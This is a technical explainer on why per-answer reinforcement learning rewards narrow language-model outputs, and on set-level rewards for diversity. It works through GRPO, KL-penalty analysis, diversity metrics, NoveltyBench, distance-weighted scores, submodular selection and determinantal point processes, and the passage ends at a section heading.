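# Set-level reinforcement learning rewards for diverse language-model outputs

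## Why does rewarding answers one at a time narrow what a model says?

During the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Normally the scorer grades each answer alone, so an answer gets the same score whether it is the fortieth copy of an idea or the only one of its kind. Models trained this way tend to repeat the same few answers. A set-level reward is a score that depends on several answers to the same prompt taken together, and it is meant to give a good answer less credit if it repeats another.

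Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each, and the dominant comparison was to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 604 of the 750 responses (80.5%) compared time to a river. Among 2,150 responses collected from 43 open-weight models for *Artificial Hivemind*, the share was 90.2%.

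Time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which makes it a favourable case for showing repetition. There is also no matching set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot but dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. People have been comparing time to a river since Heraclitus, so we can't tell from the 80% how much narrower models are than people, only that fifteen models, free to choose any metaphor, mostly chose the same one.

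Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its outputs on a few answers even though others are just as good. A "mode" here is a peak in a probability distribution, such as the one a language model assigns over all possible answers to a prompt. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B arguably showed mode collapse when it gave about 18 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue". Always giving the same birth date for Einstein is not mode collapse, because no other date is correct.

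### One training step

Most of the work on set-level rewards builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose we use GRPO to train a model on the time prompt, with a judge that gives 1 to any apt metaphor and 0 to a garbled one.

The model first writes a group of answers to the prompt. In this example the group has eight (DeepSeek used 64), of which six compare time to a river, one calls it a thief who steals the hours, and one is a garbled sentence. The judge gives the seven metaphors a 1 and the garbled sentence a 0, so the average is 0.875. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage, meaning how much better than a baseline it scored. In GRPO the baseline is the group's average, and the algorithm divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.33. Each metaphor gets an advantage of about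 +0.38, and the garbled sentence gets about −2.65. The update then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how much any one step can gain from changing a probability.

The thief answer gets an advantage of +0.38, the same as each river answer. GRPO compares answers within a group only by their scores, so their similarity to one another doesn't affect the calculation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the groups are large because an answer's advantage consists entirely of its value relative to its peers, so estimating it requires many peers.

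Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, because the update could otherwise push the model into high-scoring gibberish. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the model's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. DeepSeek set β to 0.04. Some later variants omit the penalty, including *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025), which drops it for simplicity and to save memory.

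### What the objective asks for

Leave the KL penalty out for a moment. Training then maximises expected reward, the sum over all answers of probability times reward:

J = Σ p(y) · r(y)

Suppose the answers "river" and "thief" both receive a reward of 1. A model then has an expected reward of 1 whether it splits its answers evenly between them, says "river" 99% of the time and "thief" the rest, or always says "river". If the judge instead gives "river" 0.81 and "thief" 0.80, the unique best policy is to say "river" every time. Keeping a second answer alongside the best one therefore never raises expected reward, and at best leaves it unchanged. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) had already pointed out that naively maximising this objective turns a language model into a degenerate distribution.

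This narrowing is not a defect if the user sees one answer and the score captures what the user wants, as Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Vector Policy Optimization*. They object to it in the increasingly common case where a system draws many candidates and then searches among them. Additional draws from a collapsed model are near-duplicates, so the search has few distinct candidates to choose from.

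The natural reply is that the KL penalty protects variety, because it ties the model to a starting point that was more varied. How much protection it gives is something one can calculate. The policy that maximises expected reward minus the penalty has a known form:

p\*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀ is the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, divide this expression for one answer by the same expression for another. Z cancels, which leaves the odds between the two:

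p\*(a) / p\*(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Differences in reward change the odds between two answers exponentially, and the effect is steeper when β is small. If two answers start out equally likely and score 0.9 and 0.7, a β of 0.05 multiplies the odds in favor of the better one by e⁴, about 55, which gives it 98% of their combined probability. With DeepSeek's β of 0.04, the factor is e⁵, about 148. GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example from common practice, in which β is 0.001 and a gap of only 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

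A score gap of 0.1 or 0.2 may mean little. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people per example and found that reward models and model judges matched human ratings less closely on answers where people's preferences differed. On open questions, the exponential may therefore be amplifying a difference that partly reflects the scorer's particular preferences.

Raising β does not reliably keep answers diverse. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example of two good answers that score 0.75 and 1.0, where the better one starts out nearly seven times less likely. The two become equally likely only when β is about 0.13. Above that value the common answer dominates, and below it the better one does. This balancing value differs for every pair of answers, and a larger β also leaves more probability on bad answers. They also show that switching from "reverse" to "forward" KL divergence, which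 has a reputation for covering many modes, does not by itself ensure diversity.

When two answers earn exactly equal rewards, as two correct answers do under a checker that gives 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the exponential factor is 1. The optimal policy then keeps the starting model's odds between them, whatever β is, so this kind of training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. If the river begins nine times as likely as the thief, it should end nine times as likely.

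The starting model matters, and it is already narrow. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) followed two open model families through their training stages. Responses to the same prompt already read like paraphrases of each other after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers without any reward. Preference training and reinforcement learning made the responses only modestly more similar. Even before any of these stages, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87% of completions when the prompt opened with "Sure! Happy to help." Reinforcement learning therefore cannot be the only cause of the repeated river metaphor, and it may not be the main one. But the reinforcement stage in those two families rewarded correct outputs, so the small increase in similarity is weak evidence about what happens when a reward model grades the metaphors themselves.

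### Frequent answers collect more of the reinforcement

GX-Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment that their formula does not fully explain. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model producing a single number, mostly 1, which it had favoured from the start. The formula predicts that the model should keep its initial preference, so it should not end up producing only 1 unless that preference was already extreme. But the formula describes the end point of perfect training. When rewards are equal, only the penalty holds the odds in place, and β makes it weak, so explaining the result also requires looking at what happens during training.

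Go back to the group of eight. Each river had an advantage of +0.38 and so did the thief, but there were six rivers. The update therefore pushed "river" up six times and "thief" once. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put this into an equation. They strip the problem down to a policy that picks one outcome from a list, with an adjustable score (a logit) behind each outcome's probability, and follow the gradient of expected reward. For any two outcomes i and j, with probabilities p and advantages a,

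d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

With equal advantages, the right-hand side is a(pᵢ − pⱼ), which is positive whenever i is the more likely of the two. Even a small lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it widens, with nothing in the objective to counteract it. Sampling breaks exact ties. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse follows from the objective itself, and that bonuses for exploration or randomness only delay it.

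Sinha and colleagues call this narrowing "inevitable", but that needs a qualification. If all answers in a group score the same, all advantages are zero and the model doesn't change. The river answer gains on the thief answer only while the model also gives garbled answers that score lower than both, so the exponential growth that Sinha and colleagues describe must slow as garbled answers become rarer.

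In one demonstration, an agent on a small grid can reach either of two goals with identical rewards, one by 35 paths and the other by seven. Under GRPO, even with a bonus for randomness, the agent reached both goals early in training, but later nearly every run ended at the goal with 35 paths. By analogy, an idea that a model can phrase in many ways has many paths leading to it, and training may favor it for that reason alone.

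The same researchers tested the diagnosis on language models with HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles that each have a known, finite list of valid answers. After GRPO training, sampling recovered 16% of the valid answers in causal inference, 32% in three-dimensional reconstruction and 9.5% in Boolean genetics. Dividing each reward by the answer's share of its group, which cancels the p in the equation above, gave 44%, 90% and 61%. These results suggest that the frequency effect explains much of the difference between the methods, but they compare only trained models, so they do not measure how far coverage fell from its level before GRPO training.

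*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) gives a different account, in which GRPO on average leaves the odds between two correct answers unchanged. But GRPO doesn't correct random shifts in those odds, so sampling noise makes them drift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads or dies out by luck in a finite population. The noise shrinks with the square root of the group size, so a group of 64 produces half the noise of a group of 16.

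The two accounts differ on how an update changes an answer's logit. In Sinha and colleagues' model, the logit rises in proportion to the answer's advantage times its probability. In the drift account, it rises with the advantage alone, so equally good answers grow at equal rates. A real network follows neither rule exactly, since all answers share the same weights. Under Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop, the answer that starts ahead should nearly always win, whereas under pure drift, an answer with a 10% share should take over in about one run in ten. GX-Chen's runs mostly, but not always, settled on 1, which is consistent with either account.

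In a simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), a policy chooses among tokens, three of which are equally correct. Even from a perfectly even start, GRPO collapsed onto one of the three, with chance determining which. From an uneven start, the collapse was faster and more predictable. Accuracy stayed high throughout, so someone watching only the reward curve would not have noticed the collapse. In *Density-Aware Reward Scaling*, Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested a navigation task with four equally high reward peaks. GRPO again put all of its probability on one peak, and its average reward was the highest of the three methods compared.

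In both accounts, an answer that has become rare is seldom rewarded, because GRPO learns only from what the model samples. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand turns up in about 6% of groups of 64. In the other 94%, it can't be rewarded, however good it is. In the simulation with three correct tokens, two of them became too improbable to recover.

### How to measure the narrowing

Researchers use several measures of diversity, and they do not always agree.

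The most common measure for tasks with a checkable answer is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.1, pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the model repeats one wrong answer, pass@10 is zero. Variety therefore raises pass@k only when it leads to a solution. DeepSeek's original GRPO run on mathematics raised the accuracy of a majority vote over k answers but did not raise pass@k. *DeepSeekMath* interprets this as a sign that training had mostly raised the probability of correct answers the model could already produce. For graded scores, the counterpart is best@k, the highest score among k answers.

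For open questions, one has to compare the texts themselves. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a vector of some hundreds of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors, and cosine distance is 1 minus that similarity. A set's diversity is often measured as the average distance over all pairs. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt and found an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. How high that is depends on the baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a median similarity of about 0.11 for responses to different prompts, and 0.70 to 0.72 for responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these different-idea pairs exceed 0.8. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the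 same question in the same register, but not all of it, since pairs in the original data exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs.

Counting distinct clusters avoids this problem. A classifier or a judge groups answers that mean the same thing into semantic clusters, and the diversity of the set is the number of clusters. A plain count gives a cluster of one answer the same weight as a cluster of six hundred, so some researchers report an effective number, the exponential of the entropy of the cluster shares. Schaeffer and colleagues found 37 different comparisons for time but an effective number of only 6.2. The effective number fell to 1.9 when they kept only the responses that gave a single metaphor, because a few models had listed several.

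Self-BLEU measures how much the answers in a set repeat each other's wording. It uses BLEU, a machine-translation score that measures how many short word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Self-BLEU scores each answer against the others in its set and averages the results, so a higher value means more repetition. Because it compares only wording, it does not capture repetition of an idea in different words.

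The Vendi score turns the pairwise similarities of n answers into something like a count of distinct answers. To compute it, one puts the similarities in a table, divides by n, and takes the exponential of the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. The result is 1 if all answers are identical and n if they have nothing in common. Any flaws in the similarity measure carry over to the score. Ten answers split evenly between two ideas score 2 if the ideas have a similarity of zero, but only about 1.5 if the similarity is 0.7, the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas under one prompt.

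In another experiment, they asked the same 15 models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and the measures gave very different results. The effective number of directions in which the embeddings spread, averaged over twelve topics, rose from 44 to 120, while the effective number of ideas, by a judge's labels, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be due to chance.

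## How can an item's quality be weighted by its distance from earlier items?

A reward for diversity alone would favour eight strings of random letters over eight good metaphors, so a set-level reward has to count quality too. A simple way to do both is to go through the set in order and multiply each answer's quality by its distance from the most similar earlier answer. The first answer has nothing before it and counts in full:

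score = q₁ + Σ qᵢ · min d(i, j)

Here qᵢ is the quality of answer i and d(i, j) is the distance between answers i and j. The sum runs from the second answer to the last, and the minimum covers every answer j before i.

For example, three answers might have the two-dimensional embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), with qualities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The cosine distance is 0.2 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 1 between A and C.

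In the order A, B, C, answer A scores 0.90. B is 0.2 from A, so it scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. C is far from A but only 0.4 from B, so it scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the total is 1.30. In the order A, C, B, C follows only A and scores its full 0.60, while B still scores 0.16, for a total of 1.66. In the order C, B, A, the total is 0.60 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 1.10.

The same three answers can therefore score from 1.10 to 1.66, depending on their order. Sorting them by quality gives A, B, C, which scores 1.30, so it doesn't find the best order. With two answers, the better one should go first, because swapping them lowers the total by (q₁ − q₂)(1 − d). With three, putting B between A and C cuts C's credit by more than half.

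An exact repeat scores zero, whatever its quality, because its distance from the original is zero. A distant poor answer can also beat a close good one. A and C together score 1.50, whereas A and B score 1.06, although A and C have a lower average quality (0.75 against 0.85). The weighting can favor even very poor answers, since C would stay ahead of B with any quality above 0.16.

Adding an answer at the end never lowers the total, so longer lists score higher unless the set size is fixed. Adding one at the front can lower it. For example, the list A, C scores 1.50, but B, A, C scores 1.22.

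The scale of the distance also matters. Cosine distance runs from 0 to 2, so an answer whose embedding points in the opposite direction from an earlier one would earn twice its quality. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, cap the distance at 1, while *Forty Shades of Blue* halves it. Embeddings of real answers also tend to be too close together. Schaeffer and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas. At that similarity, the thief metaphor would earn only about 0.3 of its quality after a river metaphor. Another river metaphor, with a similarity of 0.8 to the first, would earn 0.2 of its quality, so it would match the thief metaphor's reward if its quality were one and a half times as high.

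### Smallest or average distance, earlier or all answers

One can use the average distance instead of the smallest, or compare each answer with all the others instead of only the earlier ones. The table shows the rewards for A, B and C under each combination, with the answers taken in that order where order matters.

| Distance used | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, to earlier answers | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
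| Average, to earlier answers | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1.48 |
| Smallest, to all other answers | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Average, to all other answers | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.20 |

The average lets a distant answer make up for a near-duplicate. If a second copy of A follows A and C, its average distance from them is 0.5, so it earns 0.45 even though it adds nothing. The average can even be higher for a set that repeats answers. Two copies of A and two of C have an average pairwise distance of 0.67, compared with 0.40 for four answers spaced evenly between the directions of A and C. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses the smallest distance instead, so that one outlier cannot hide a cluster of near-identical answers. But the smallest distance depends on a single pair, so one misleading embedding can remove an answer's credit.

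Comparing each answer with all the others removes the dependence on order. This suits GRPO, which samples answers independently, so any order among them would be arbitrary and the first of six river metaphors would get full credit by luck. But if each answer is weighted by its smallest distance to any other, the original is penalised along with the copy. In a set of A, a second A, and C, both copies of A earn zero and the total is 0.60, while comparing each answer only with earlier ones gives 1.50. Even without exact copies, C earns more than A in the table's third row, although C is the worst of the three answers.

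### NoveltyBench, where an answer is either new or not

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, replace the graded distance with a yes-or-no judgment. Their benchmark samples several answers to each of 1,100 open-ended prompts, 100 of them written for the purpose and the rest taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. An answer counts only if it starts a new semantic cluster:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

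Here k is the number of answers, and uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, derived from a reward model. The factor newᵢ is 1 if no earlier answer belongs to the same cluster as answer i and 0 otherwise. The patience p is the probability that a user who has read one answer asks for another, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.8. The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1.

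With ten answers, the first carries 22% of the weight, the second 18% and the tenth 3%. A model that gives one perfect answer and repeats it nine times therefore gets a utility of 2.24 out of 10. Order matters too, because a repeat pushes the next new idea further down the list, where fewer users would see it.

Two answers belong to the same cluster if a user who has seen one would gain little from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a small classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100 pairs according to the main text, or 71% according to an appendix. Its mistakes can change the reward a lot because there is no partial credit. If the classifier groups B with A, B gets nothing, and if it separates them, B gets its full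 quality before the patience discount. Under cosine distance, B would have gotten a fifth of its quality in either case.

Among the 20 models in the original evaluation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest utility, 2.36, barely above that of a perfect answer repeated ten times. GPT-4o produced 2.88 clusters in ten answers and had a utility of 3.27. Gemma 2 became less varied with size, from 5.66 clusters at 2 billion parameters to 3.25 at 9 billion and 3.03 at 27 billion. Its smallest version had the highest utility of the 20 models, 4.63. The most varied model, Llama 3.2 1B, produced 6.74 clusters, but its utility was only 2.81, so many of its distinct answers must have been poor. NoveltyBench's public leaderboard, with scores dated March 2025, gives the same utilities but lists every cluster count as one higher, so counts from the two sources shouldn't be compared.

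Zhang and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting three of the models. Asking for unique answers in the system prompt, or paraphrasing the question, helped only a little. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one made all three models' answers roughly as diverse as those of eight human writers, who were benchmark authors. These models could evidently produce the other answers but rarely did when sampled independently.

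Newer models have not clearly improved. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.33 clusters and a utility of 4.01 for Qwen3.5-9B on 400 of the prompts. That utility would have placed it second among the 20 models of 2025. Albalak and colleagues drew 64 answers per prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 100 hand-written prompts, and the answers averaged 2.8 clusters per prompt. When a separately trained 8-billion-parameter model wrote a different hint for each of the 64 attempts, the average rose to 28.5 clusters, and judged quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3 out of 100.

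Another prompting method, in which the model writes a random string and uses it to choose its answer, has had mixed results. Misaki and Akiba (2025) report in *String Seed of Thought* that their method gave more varied answers on NoveltyBench than paraphrasing or a higher temperature did, without a loss of quality. But when *Forty Shades of Blue* tested it on Qwen3-8B, the average embedding distance fell from 0.258 to 0.239 and the quality score from 4.90 to 0.46.

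Scores also depend on the benchmark version. The v1.1 protocol uses a language model for grouping and scoring instead of the original classifier and reward model.

### Choosing a varied set from a pool

The idea of weighing an item against what is already on the list comes from information retrieval. In 1998 Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed maximal marginal relevance, a rule for ordering search results and picking sentences for a summary. It builds the list one item at a time, each time adding the item with the highest value of

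λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · largest similarity to an item already chosen

The largest similarity belongs to the nearest item, so this is the smallest-distance rule with subtraction in place of multiplication. With quality as relevance and λ at 0.5, A is chosen first. B then has a value of 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0 and C has a value of 0.3, so C is chosen second. With λ at 0.9, a second copy of A would have a value of 0.71, more than B (0.64) or C (0.54), whereas under multiplication a copy has a value of zero at any setting.

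Operations researchers have studied dispersion problems, such as where to put shops or hazardous depots so that they are far apart. One version maximises the smallest distance between any two chosen sites, and another maximises the sum of the distances. For the smallest-distance version, Ravi, Rosenkrantz and Tayi showed in 1994 that a greedy method, which keeps adding the site farthest from those already chosen, achieves at least half of the best possible value. The proof needs the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Cosine distance can violate this inequality. For example, if the distance from A to B is 0.2 and from B to C is 0.4, the detour is 0.6, but the direct distance from A to C can be 1. Straight-line distance between the embeddings satisfies the inequality.

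A better-known guarantee concerns submodular functions, which are set functions with diminishing returns. Formally, f is submodular if adding an item x to a small set S gains at least as much as adding it to a larger set T that contains S:

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The guarantee also requires that the function is monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers its value, and that it is zero for the empty set. The only constraint must be a limit on the number of items.

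Some diversity scores meet these conditions, such as the number of clusters a set covers and the sum of the best quality found in each cluster. The sum of pairwise distances is not submodular, because a new item adds more distances when the set is larger.

The sequential score also lacks diminishing returns, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply. The score depends on order, so to treat it as a function of a set, give each set the score of its best order. Adding A to {B} then raises the score from 0.80 to 1.06, a gain of 0.26, but adding A to the larger set {B, C} raises it from 1.04 to 1.66, a gain of 0.62. Greedy selection happens to find the best order in this example, but it can miss the best set. If the qualities of A, B and C were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 and we wanted two answers, it would pick B and then C, for a total of 1.08, although A and C together would score 1.40.

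Both guarantees apply to picking from an existing pool, such as when a system samples 50 answers and shows the user five. They don't cover what a model learns when the same score is its reward.

### Dividing by redundancy

*DRA-GRPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses submodularity in GRPO training in a different way. It focuses on mathematics problems, where quite different solutions can earn almost the same reward. In one example, a concise derivation scored 2.782 and an exploratory solution with repeated self-checks scored 2.855. Across prompts, the gap between two solutions' rewards usually had little or no correlation with the distance between their texts.

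The method divides each answer's reward by 1 plus the sum of its cosine similarities to all the other answers in the group. A, B and C would get 0.9/1.8 = 0.50, 0.8/2.4 = 0.33 and 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, so C now ranks above B but still below A. Copies keep part of their reward. For example, six identical answers each keep a sixth, so together they earn what one would earn alone.

How much this helps a rare answer depends on the embedding. Suppose a group has six identical river metaphors and one thief metaphor, all with a reward of 1. If the thief metaphor had zero similarity to the river metaphors, its weighted reward would be six times that of each river metaphor. At a more realistic similarity of 0.7, each river metaphor gets 1/6.7 = 0.15 and the thief metaphor gets 1/5.2 = 0.19, only 1.3 times as much.

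Chen and colleagues derive the sum of similarities from a submodular function called a graph cut. But when one answer is compared with the rest, the formula is a plain sum, so each further copy adds the same amount to the denominator. The greedy guarantee also doesn't apply, because the method doesn't select answers. Their other justification is more convincing. The sum estimates how densely the model samples around an answer, and dividing by that density lets rare and common good answers contribute about equally to the update. Sinha and colleagues correct for an answer's share of its group in nearly the same way.

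Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 7,000 problems and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks. The adjustment raised average accuracy by 1.9 points to 56.7% for GRPO, and by 2.2 points to 58.2% for Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation. On the newer Qwen3-4B, the gain over Dr. GRPO was smaller, from 73.3% to 74.1%. One of the benchmarks, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so the 6.7-point gain over GRPO there amounts to two more correct answers. The averages suggest a small benefit to accuracy, but they do not measure whether the solutions became more varied.

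### Which versions have been used in training?

No published training run appears to multiply each answer's quality by its smallest distance from the earlier answers. A likely reason is that GRPO's samples have no order. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a model to write its whole set in one response, which does put the answers in order, but it rewards the number of correct answers in the list. Models have been trained with several scores closely related to the sequential one, nearly all of which compare each answer with the whole group.

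*Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to weighting an item's quality by its distance from earlier items. For each prompt, the model writes six answers, each under a different label such as "You are role 3". Each answer gets a reward for quality, and those that pass a quality threshold also get a bonus proportional to their smallest distance from the other five. With Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode off, training raised the average embedding distance on NoveltyBench prompts from 0.224 to 0.470 and the quality score from 4.58 to 5.47. With reasoning on, the distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On a task that asks for ideas for future scientific papers, with reasoning off, the distance hardly changed (0.155 to 0.176).

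The role labels explain part of the gain, but the trained model was still 77% more diverse by embedding distance than the untrained model with the same labels. The gain was smaller when a separate classifier judged whether two answers differed. With reasoning off, its score on NoveltyBench rose only from 0.493 to 0.537. Embedding distance is close to what the model was trained to increase, so some of that larger rise was to be expected.

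Albalak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward equal to an answer's quality times its average distance from the other seven answers in its group, as a baseline for their hint-writing method. Across 64 answers per prompt, the average pairwise distance rose from 0.123 to 0.260 and the number of clusters from 18.1 to 37.1, while judged quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5. They measured distance with a different embedding model from the one used in training, which makes the gain more credible. Some of the added distance may reflect style, though, because the trained model also became terse. When asked to describe a time traveller's first impression of a new era, it wrote a single line where the original model had written a paragraph.

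*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies quality by a diversity score from a classifier. Albalak and colleagues describe the score as the share of the other answers that fall outside an answer's own cluster. In a group of eight answers with six rivers, each river gets 2/7 and the thief gets 1, a much wider gap than embeddings would give. But when Albalak and colleagues ran the method, the number of clusters rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, which is within the margin of error, and the average distance did not increase.

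Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on a softer version, quality × (1 + 2 × average distance), in which a copy keeps its basic quality and distance only adds to it. Standard GRPO with two answers per prompt lowered NoveltyBench utility from the untrained model's 4.01 to 3.44, while eight answers raised it to 4.12. Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the group average that GRPO subtracts, which here includes the other answers' diversity bonuses. When they kept the reward but changed how each answer receives credit, utility rose to 4.61 with two answers and 4.68 with eight.

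*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to rewrite examples for later fine-tuning. It rewards each valid rewrite for its marginal contribution to diversity, which is how much including that rewrite changes the diversity of the set of valid rewrites. Invalid rewrites do not count towards the distances, so a nonsensical rewrite cannot earn credit for being unusual.

All of these rewards depend on a distance that reflects what users would consider different, and embeddings do not always provide one. *Beyond pass@k* (2026) trained models to write several programs for the same task and found that embedding-space diversity was a weak reward. Penalising programs that shared the same words worked much better, and a similarity score from JPlag, a tool for detecting plagiarised code, worked best.

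## How does a determinant measure the spread of a whole set?

Distance scores compare answers two at a time, and the sequential score also changes with the order of the answers. A determinant combines the similarities between all the answers in a set into one number, which stays the same if the answers are reordered.

Take two answers whose embeddings have length 1. Write their cosine similarities in a two-by-two table, or matrix, with 1s on the diagonal because each answer is identical to itself, and their similarity s in the other two cells. The determinant is the product of the diagonal cells minus the product of the other two:

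det = 1 · 1 − s · s = 1 − s²

For two answers, the determinant is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The vectors representing the answers are two sides of a parallelogram, and the determinant is the square of its area.

To include quality, we multiply each vector by its answer's quality. Better answers then have longer vectors and span a larger parallelogram, and the determinant becomes q₁² · q₂² · (1 − s²). The table gives the results for A, B and C, the three answers from the previous section, with qualities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

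| Pair | Similarity | Determinant | Determinant with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.187 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0.292 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.147 |

The sequential score and the determinant rank the pairs in the same order, but the determinant penalizes poor answers more. Under the determinant, pairing A with C scores higher than pairing A with B only if C's quality is above 0.48, compared with 0.16 under the sequential score.

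With three answers, the determinant is the squared volume of a slanted box whose edges are the answers' vectors. No two of A, B and C are alike, but their determinant is 0 because B is exactly 0.8 times A plus 0.6 times C, so all three vectors lie in a plane and the box has no volume. If A is a river metaphor and C a thief metaphor, B might be a river that steals the hours. A reader could well count that as a third idea, but the determinant is still 0 because B adds no new direction.

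Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a few answers will rarely lie in a plane, but the volume still shrinks quickly as answers are added. Four answers with a pairwise similarity of 0.7, which is typical for different ideas under one prompt, have a determinant of 0.084, and eight have a determinant of 0.0013. Determinants are therefore hard to compare between sets of different sizes. With qualities below 1, every added answer makes the determinant smaller, so A alone has a larger determinant (0.81) than any pair in the table.

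### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process, or DPP, turns these volumes into probabilities. In the form that machine-learning researchers mostly use, the chance of drawing a set S is proportional to the determinant of the part of the similarity matrix that belongs to S:

Pr(S) = det(L_S) / det(L + I)

Here L is the matrix for all available items, with quality included, and I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The denominator is the sum of the determinants of all subsets, counting the empty set as 1. For A, B and C it is 1 + 1.81 + 0.63 + 0 = 3.44, so the process draws A and C together 8.5% of the time and never draws all three. If it must draw exactly two, it draws A and C 47% of the time, A and B 30% and B and C 24%.

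*Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) describes DPPs as models of repulsion that arise in quantum physics and random matrix theory. Many other probabilistic models become intractable when items repel each other, whereas a DPP allows exact and efficient sampling. Kulesza and Taskar use DPPs to choose varied search results, pick sentences for a summary and build timelines of news stories.

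### Why not average the distances?

Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, used the determinant to train a population of agents to solve a task in different ways. They represent each agent by the actions it takes in a sample of situations, and add the determinant of the agents' similarity matrix to their total reward. Earlier methods used the average distance between agents. Parker-Holder and colleagues object that this average can favour clusters of near-identical agents, as it favoured the copies of A and C, and that it grows without limit as the clusters move apart.

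Their example is a small task with five equally good solutions, four at the corners of a square and one at its centre. When five agents cover all five solutions, the pairwise distances between them add up to 19.3. If the agent at the centre copies one at a corner instead, the sum rises to 20.5, even though the population has lost a solution. The determinant falls from a positive value to zero.

The result in this example depends on the similarity measure. With plain dot products, five points in a plane would have a determinant of zero even if they were all different. Parker-Holder and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, where similarity decreases as the squared distance between two points grows. Any set of distinct points then has a positive determinant. A, B and C would score about 0.15 instead of 0, so a blend of two answers would count as a third answer.

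They also prove that if there are at least as many distinct optimal policies as agents, some weight on the determinant makes every best population consist of different optimal policies. The theorem does not give the weight, so their algorithm switches between two values during training, based on which has been improving the reward. Each agent has its own network, so different agents can specialise in different solutions, whereas a language model that answers the same prompt eight times uses one network for all eight answers.

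### DQO

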